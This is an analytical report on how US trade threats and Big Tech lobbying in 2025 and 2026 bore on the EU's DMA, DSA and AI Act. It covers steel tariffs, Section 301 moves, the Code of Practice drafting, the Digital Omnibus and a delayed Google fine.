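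His remarks to reporters were milder. De La Feld (2025) reported in *US administration presses EU for big-tech* that he wanted the EU to find a "balanced approach" rather than eliminate its rules. Greer complained that the DMA's thresholds often applied almost exclusively to American companies, and he called enforcement "quite aggressive".

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, answered that the rules were the same for everyone in the single market (Corlin, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*). Ribera said the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025), and later called the American approach blackmail.

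Trump had imposed the steel tariff on most of the world for reasons unrelated to digital rules, mainly Chinese overproduction. He could therefore offer relief from it without giving up anything he had sought from the EU on technology. The EU disputes that the DMA is a barrier of the same kind as a tariff. Defenders of the offer would have to assume that it is in order to argue that this is a normal trade negotiation, in which each side gives up a barrier the other dislikes.

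### Named companies and visa bans

The American response became more specific after the Commission fined X under the DSA in December 2025. On 16 December USTR accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing" lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives against American service companies. It said American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services, and it named nine companies that did well in the American market: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify.

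Retaliation would hurt the companies on the list, most of which have nothing to do with the DMA or DSA. Mistral had itself asked for a delay to the AI Act. The Commission replied that its rules applied equally and that it would keep enforcing them. The day before, Šefčovič had said that the EU had adopted its rules democratically and would "protect our tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025).

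A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA. The others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had threatened such bans in May. The Commission condemned the bans and said it could respond "swiftly and decisively" to defend its regulatory autonomy.

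The visa bans are the only one of these steps that the United States carried out. They are also the furthest from trade policy, because banning a campaigner from entering the country does nothing about discrimination against an American company, and the State Department's complaint was about speech.

### Talks and new threats in 2026

In spring 2026 Šefčovič returned from Washington with a proposal for a "digital dialogue". Corlin and Tadeo, in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, quote him as saying, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk". He suggested that both sides wanted to protect children online and keep digital markets competitive. The Americans were not interested in reviving the formal council that had handled such questions under Biden. They preferred direct talks on specific issues, and they did not lower the steel tariff.

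Šefčovič ruled out changes to legislation, but Lutnick had asked the EU to apply its existing rules more gently. The Commission could open fewer cases or impose smaller fines without breaking its promise never to bargain over the law.

The EU finalised its side of the Turnberry deal in May. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that in June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes. PBS's *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* notes that the deal did not cover these taxes and that it was unclear how Trump would carry out the threat. The Commission could not have agreed to drop these taxes as part of the deal, because national governments set them.

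On 21 July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump for a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and DSA. They wrote in anticipation of a fine on Google, which the Commission announced on 23 July.

Greer responded that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, 2026, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*). On 24 July Trump wrote that the United States would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" into the "robbing" of American companies. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely" reversed and followed by a substantial tariff (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*).

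According to Corlin and Ruffino (2026), in *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, Pinho said that the Commission saw a call for dialogue "which we fully embrace" but would preserve the EU's regulatory autonomy. Greer wanted the EU to hold off on enforcement while they talked, whereas the Commission wanted to keep enforcing the law during the talks.

The EU also avoided escalation. Its €93 billion package of countermeasures had been on hold since the Turnberry deal, and the Commission extended the suspension a week after Trump's post (European Commission, *EU extends suspension EU rebalancing measures against United States*, 2026).

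In the next public clash, on 14 August, the United States urged the EU to ease its rules on companies' responsibility for their supply chains, arguing that the EU had promised these rules would not hamper trade, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). The EU had already narrowed the rules and pushed back against the demand to ease them further, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). Washington could point to a commitment in the joint statement that names these rules, but it has no equivalent for the DMA.

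In October the United States reportedly restated its steel offer as a warning. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner, quoted a Politico report that the United States would not lower tariffs on steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. Politico cited two unnamed sources, who said the Commission had passed the message on to EU governments. The Commission declined to comment.

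### Did Trump's announcement lead to a case?

USTR had apparently not opened a Section 301 investigation by early November. It has to issue a formal notice to open one, and a president's social media post does not do that.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), updated on 2 November, uses USTR's records to list six investigations opened since Trump returned to office. They cover Brazil, China's compliance with an earlier trade deal, industrial overcapacity in 16 economies, forced labour in 60 economies, intellectual property in Vietnam and drug prices in Germany. None concerns the EU's digital rules, although ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* had welcomed Trump's announcement as the start of an investigation more than three months earlier.

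TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* pointed to the dormant investigations of digital services taxes from Trump's first term as a possible shortcut to tariffs. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* includes those cases, which cover 11 jurisdictions. They would be an awkward basis for punishing the EU over a Google fine, because they concern taxes.

The Brazilian case shows that the administration can follow through. USTR opened it in July 2025, partly over digital trade and electronic payments, and the United States imposed a 25% tariff a year later. A case against the EU on the same schedule would take until well into 2027.

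Two other Section 301 cases, which are easy to confuse with the digital dispute, already affect European exports. In July 2026 the United States imposed tariffs of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, including the EU, saying they did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. The EU did not retaliate, because the tariff stayed within the 15% cap.

In November Greer found that manufacturing overcapacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with public comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on China*, 2026). The EU rejected the accusation (Frankl, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*, 2026). Both sets of tariffs help replace those the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026, and neither is based on the DMA, DSA or AI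 Act.

### What other countries agreed to

Washington has obtained more concessions from some smaller trading partners. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In an agreement signed that October, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to make American social media platforms and cloud providers pay into a domestic fund.

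South Korea's promise is the closest to what Washington wants from the EU. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea and the United States committed to ensure that American companies "are not discriminated against" in laws on digital services, including "online platform regulations". Greer said the European deal contained this kind of language. Korea had only been considering a law similar to the DMA, so the clause could discourage it from passing one, whereas the EU would have had to weaken a law it was already enforcing.

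Even the Korean clause did not end the pressure. USTR's list of Section 301 matters includes a later petition about Korea's treatment of Coupang, an online retailer based in the United States that does most of its business in Korea.

### The anti-coercion instrument

The EU has a law for situations like this one. Its anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The process has several steps:

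1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. EU governments decide whether it amounts to coercion. This takes at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to settle the matter through talks.
4. If the talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, or with restrictions on services, investment, public contracts or intellectual property rights.

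The instrument is a serious threat to the United States because it gives the EU power over services, and the United States sells more services to the EU than it buys. The €93 billion package applies almost entirely to goods.

Trump's threat of August 2025 fits the definition closely, since he demanded that countries remove particular laws or face tariffs. The steel offer is less clear, because the United States had imposed that tariff for other reasons and was offering to lower it. Still, keeping a tariff in place to get a law changed could also count as coercion. The instrument also requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern. Washington would say that discrimination is such a concern, so the dispute over the DMA's effects would also matter to this assessment.

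The larger obstacle is probably political, because the United States could answer with higher tariffs, and European governments depend on it for defence and much of their cloud computing. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for using the instrument in January 2026, but he was responding to Trump's tariff threats over Greenland, which Trump soon withdrew. In the digital dispute, the EU has so far chosen talks. These had not lowered the steel tariff from 50% by 1 December, according to Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026).

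## Has the pressure weakened the rules or their enforcement?

The EU has softened some of its AI rules since early 2025. It has not weakened the text of the DMA or DSA, the main targets of the American threats, and it has continued to fine American companies under both. Trade pressure almost certainly delayed one large fine by a few days. Its influence on the AI rules is harder to establish, because many European companies and governments wanted the same changes.

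Two campaign groups that research lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, see a stronger link. They argue that technology companies are using the US government to obtain weaker rules and enforcement, and they treat complaints about trade barriers as part of that effort. Marinescu (2025) reports in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* that they criticize the International Center for Law & Economics and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation as industry mouthpieces that describe European rules as trade barriers.

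Both groups have published several relevant studies. They campaign for tighter limits on lobbying, so they have a stake in finding undue influence, just as ITIF's funders have a stake in finding discrimination.

### Who had access to the Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves much of the detail on general-purpose models to the Code of Practice. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment.

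Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025, draws on interviews with insiders and confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. It found that model developers could attend separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. These fifteen included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Mistral was among the European developers involved.

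The other 350 or so organisations included charities, publishers and small businesses. They had to submit questions through an app, where participants voted on them, and the Commission's AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could not unmute themselves and could only react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when the office told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to one participant.

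Kroet reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had taken part "through the same channels". His account is hard to reconcile with workshops held only for developers. But there was a practical case for holding them, since a voluntary code achieves little if developers refuse to sign it.

Changes to the text are better evidence of influence than access is. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for assessment of the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be made optional for developers of the most powerful models. The experts made that change in the third draft, published in March 2025. They also replaced a duty to investigate the copyright status of other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

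Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act protested that they had never meant such risks to be optional, Fortune reported. One of them, Brando Benifei, suspected American pressure but called it "very naive" to think that the change would satisfy the Trump administration.

The groups wrote in the April study that the companies had "successfully weaponised the US government". As evidence they cited Trump's February tariff memorandum and an April letter in which the US Mission to the EU called the code too burdensome and pushed for a pause in the AI Act. The letter came too late to explain the changes that the experts made in March, but the memorandum could have had some effect. Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* quotes an AI Office official as saying that the American companies had not changed their approach to the code because of the new administration.

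The Commission did not grant the pause Washington wanted. It published the final code in July 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect that August as planned. Signatories with the most powerful models must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination stayed off that list, but signatories must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks. The experts dropped the checks on outside datasets but asked for technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright. Google and Microsoft got much of what they asked for and signed the code.

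### What the lobbying figures can show

The groups' October 2025 study used the EU's transparency register, in which organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their budgets. According to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, the groups added up the lowest value of each declared range, so the totals are minimums. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) gives yearly totals for the digital industry of €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Meta spent €10 million, the most of any company.

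The industry employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023. Marinescu reports that large technology companies had 146 meetings with senior Commission officials and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025.

Part of the increase in spending may only reflect better records. Since December 2024, companies have had to register before meeting mid-level Commission officials, not just senior ones, and the number of digital organisations on the register rose from 565 to 733. The ten biggest spenders account for only €9 million of the €38 million increase since 2023. The rest came from outside the top ten, where most newly registered organisations would be.

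The total also combines companies with different aims. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* lists the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica among the top ten. European telecoms companies have lobbied for the network usage fees that Google and Meta oppose.

The topics of the companies' meetings are more informative than their spending. AI came up in 58 of the 146 Commission meetings, the DSA in 17 and the DMA in 16. American trade threats concentrated on the DMA and DSA, but the meetings were more often about AI, where the Commission was still working out the details. The AI rules are also the ones the EU later softened. This pattern fits ordinary lobbying better than a response to tariffs.

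The groups, too, see pressure from Washington as only one cause. A Computerworld article reposted by MINCOM, Cuba's communications ministry, quotes them in Spanish as describing a "toxic mix" of Europe's own deregulation, aggressive pressure from the Trump administration and growing lobbying budgets.

DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, said that it had grown because European industry was digitalising, and that European chief executives were worried about complex rules. Amazon said it engaged on issues that mattered to its customers and sellers, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*.

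In June 2026 the groups put technology companies' spending at €73 million a year, according to Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament. The newer study counted only organisations that spend more than €1 million each, so its figure does not show a fall from €151 million. The groups also said that big technology companies aligned with the Trump administration in opposing enforcement, according to *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026).

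### The Digital Omnibus, article by article

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the data protection regulation (GDPR) and other digital laws. It would not change the substance of the DMA or DSA.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying papers. One of its examples concerns a public database. Suppose a company makes a tool that sorts job applications by the language they are written in. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but the company can exempt its tool if it concludes the tool poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Article 49(2) then requires the company to list the tool in an EU database, where outsiders can see that it has claimed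 the exemption.

The Commission proposed deleting that paragraph. Dot Europe, another association with large American members, had asked for companies in this position to be exempt from registration. DigitalEurope had gone further and asked the EU to abolish mandatory registration of AI systems.

The proposal closely matches Dot Europe's request. The groups exaggerate when they say it would have given companies "a blank check", because regulators could still have asked for a company's written assessment. But the public would have lost an easy way to find out which companies had exempted themselves.

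Parliament and the member states' governments refused to delete the paragraph on registration. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which they adopted in July 2026, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", although companies now have to supply less information. The table compares this change with two others that the groups examined.

| Subject | Industry request | Commission proposal | Final law |
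|---|---|---|---|
| Registering exempted systems | No registration | Delete the duty | Duty kept but simplified |
| Rules for high-risk systems | Delay until at least 12 months after standards are ready | Delay of up to 16 months, linked to standards | Fixed delay of 12 or 16 months |
| Using sensitive data to detect bias | Extend to all AI systems and models | Extend where necessary | Extend where strictly necessary |

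The delay was the industry's biggest success. Rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028 instead of August 2027, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026). The groups wrote that a year-long campaign by the Trump administration and large technology companies to delay the act "has clearly paid off".

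Other parts of the final law go against the companies' wishes or have little to do with them. Lawmakers banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with compliance required by 2 December 2026. They also gave the AI Office more power over AI systems that run on a company's own general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large online platforms. Most of the companies under this closer supervision are probably American. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists these additions alongside the delays.

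The GDPR changes still had to go through the legislative process as of July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The groups' study covers these changes at greater length than it covers the AI Act.

### Did the lobbying or the trade threats cause the changes?

When a proposal matches a lobbying paper, the lobbyist may have persuaded the Commission, or the Commission may have reached the same view by itself or heard it from someone else. For example, the groups conclude in their study that insurers, rather than technology companies, were mainly responsible for a proposal to loosen the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, even though technology companies would benefit too.

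Some of the matches are also looser than the groups suggest. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who "abuse" their right to access their personal data. Germany had lobbied for this, and the groups trace the idea to a Google paper sent to the German government in August 2025. But Google had proposed a different ground, which would let companies refuse when answering would take disproportionate effort.

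The Omnibus as a whole has good alternative explanations. In September 2024, before Trump's election, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi named regulation as one cause of Europe's weak competitiveness in a report for the Commission. Von der Leyen then set her commissioners a target of cutting red tape by at least 25%, or 35% for smaller companies. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act in June 2025, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for one in July.

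Technical standards, which tell companies how to comply with the high-risk rules, were also late. The lawmakers give this as a reason for the delay, and it is a good one, because companies would otherwise have had to meet requirements before knowing how to prove they had met them. European manufacturers of machinery and medical devices gain at least as much from the extra time as American AI developers do.

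The Commission's statements are not much help here. In October 2025, Kroet reported, it still said it was not considering a pause in the AI Act. The next month it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply when the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* asked them to respond to the groups' January study. DigitalEurope and others rejected the claims in a later Corporate Europe Observatory report about a planned consumer law.

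In the lobbying passages that the January study quotes, companies argue that the AI Act and the GDPR are burdensome, unclear or bad for innovation. None of the passages calls either law a trade barrier. The study is therefore good evidence that the Commission adopted positions that industry favoured, but weak evidence that it did so because of the trade-barrier claim.

It is also unclear whether American pressure led the Commission to drop the AI liability directive, which it proposed in 2022 to make it easier for people to win compensation for harm caused by AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. CTech's *Can EU laws hold against Big Tech's power play?* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the aim was to encourage investment and denied that American lobbying was the reason. It also reports that EU officials took the decision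 as a sign that digital laws could become bargaining chips in talks with Washington.

The Commission said it withdrew the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and the directive had indeed made little progress in more than two years. The announcement came ten days before Trump signed his tariff memorandum, though the new administration's hostility to AI regulation may already have made the proposal easier to abandon.

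### One fine delayed, and the cases that went ahead

The best evidence that trade affected enforcement is the Commission's handling of its September 2025 antitrust fine against Google for abusing its dominance in advertising technology. The Commission had planned to announce the decision on 1 September. It held back while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in Reuters' *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties* (2025).

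MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had opposed the Google fine, in what it called "a highly irregular move". An American antitrust official reportedly also suggested a delay, while advising the Commission to keep the case separate from the trade talks. Von der Leyen's team then shelved the announcement, according to MLex. Šefčovič later said that using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts (2025), in *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU's Google fine*).

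Bloomberg Law's *Google's Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) separately reported that senior Commission officials feared for the trade deal. Several independent accounts and the lack of a real denial from Šefčovič leave little doubt that trade concerns caused the delay.

But the delay lasted only four days. The Commission announced the fine on 5 September, before the United States had formally cut its car tariffs, as Macfarlanes' *Google adtech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement* recounts. There is also no sign that the Commission reduced the amount. TechRepublic's *EU Delays Fining Google for Ad Tech Monopoly to Avoid Trump Backlash* reported that sources expected Google's smallest EU antitrust fine so far, which would have meant less than €1.49 billion. The actual fine was about twice that.

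The Commission fined Apple, Meta and Google despite earlier fears that it would abandon its DMA cases. According to CTech, the Financial Times reported in January 2025 that the Commission was reconsidering its investigations of the three companies and might drop them, partly because of Trump's election.

Trade pressure could still have reduced or delayed the fines. Apple's and Meta's were each less than 2% of the legal maximum, although the DMA's duties had applied for only about a year. Under the DMA, the Commission must try to finish such cases within 12 months. It opened cases against Apple, Meta and Google on the same day, then fined Apple and Meta after 13 months and Google after 28. Trade pressure may have been one reason for the longer wait, but the Commission was also negotiating with Google over changes to its search results. Outsiders have no good way to separate the two causes,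 and they cannot count the investigations that the Commission might have opened under less trade pressure.

### Does softening the rules invite more pressure?

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a different criticism of the Omnibus, *Thrown under the omnibus*, with funding from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that supports digital rights campaigns. The paper accepts that European companies face overlapping rules and that the Draghi report and European businesses helped to prompt the package. It mainly objects that the Omnibus concedes Washington's central argument, that Europe lags in technology because it regulates too much, and so encourages Washington to ask for more.

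The ECFR commentary notes that when EU officials presented the package to their American counterparts in November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed it and asked for weaker digital rules in exchange for lower steel tariffs. ECFR argues that the Trump administration sees a half-open door as an invitation "to force its way through". It recommends that the EU simplify overlapping rules and enforce the rest more strictly.

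Later events fit this argument but don't prove it. American threats continued after the Omnibus, but they also followed the fines on X and Google, so they came whether the EU softened its rules or enforced them. The Omnibus also hadn't offered the gentler treatment under the DMA and DSA that Lutnick wanted.

Canada is a better test, because it did what Washington asked and dropped its digital services tax. Four months later, Trump broke off trade talks again over a television advertisement.
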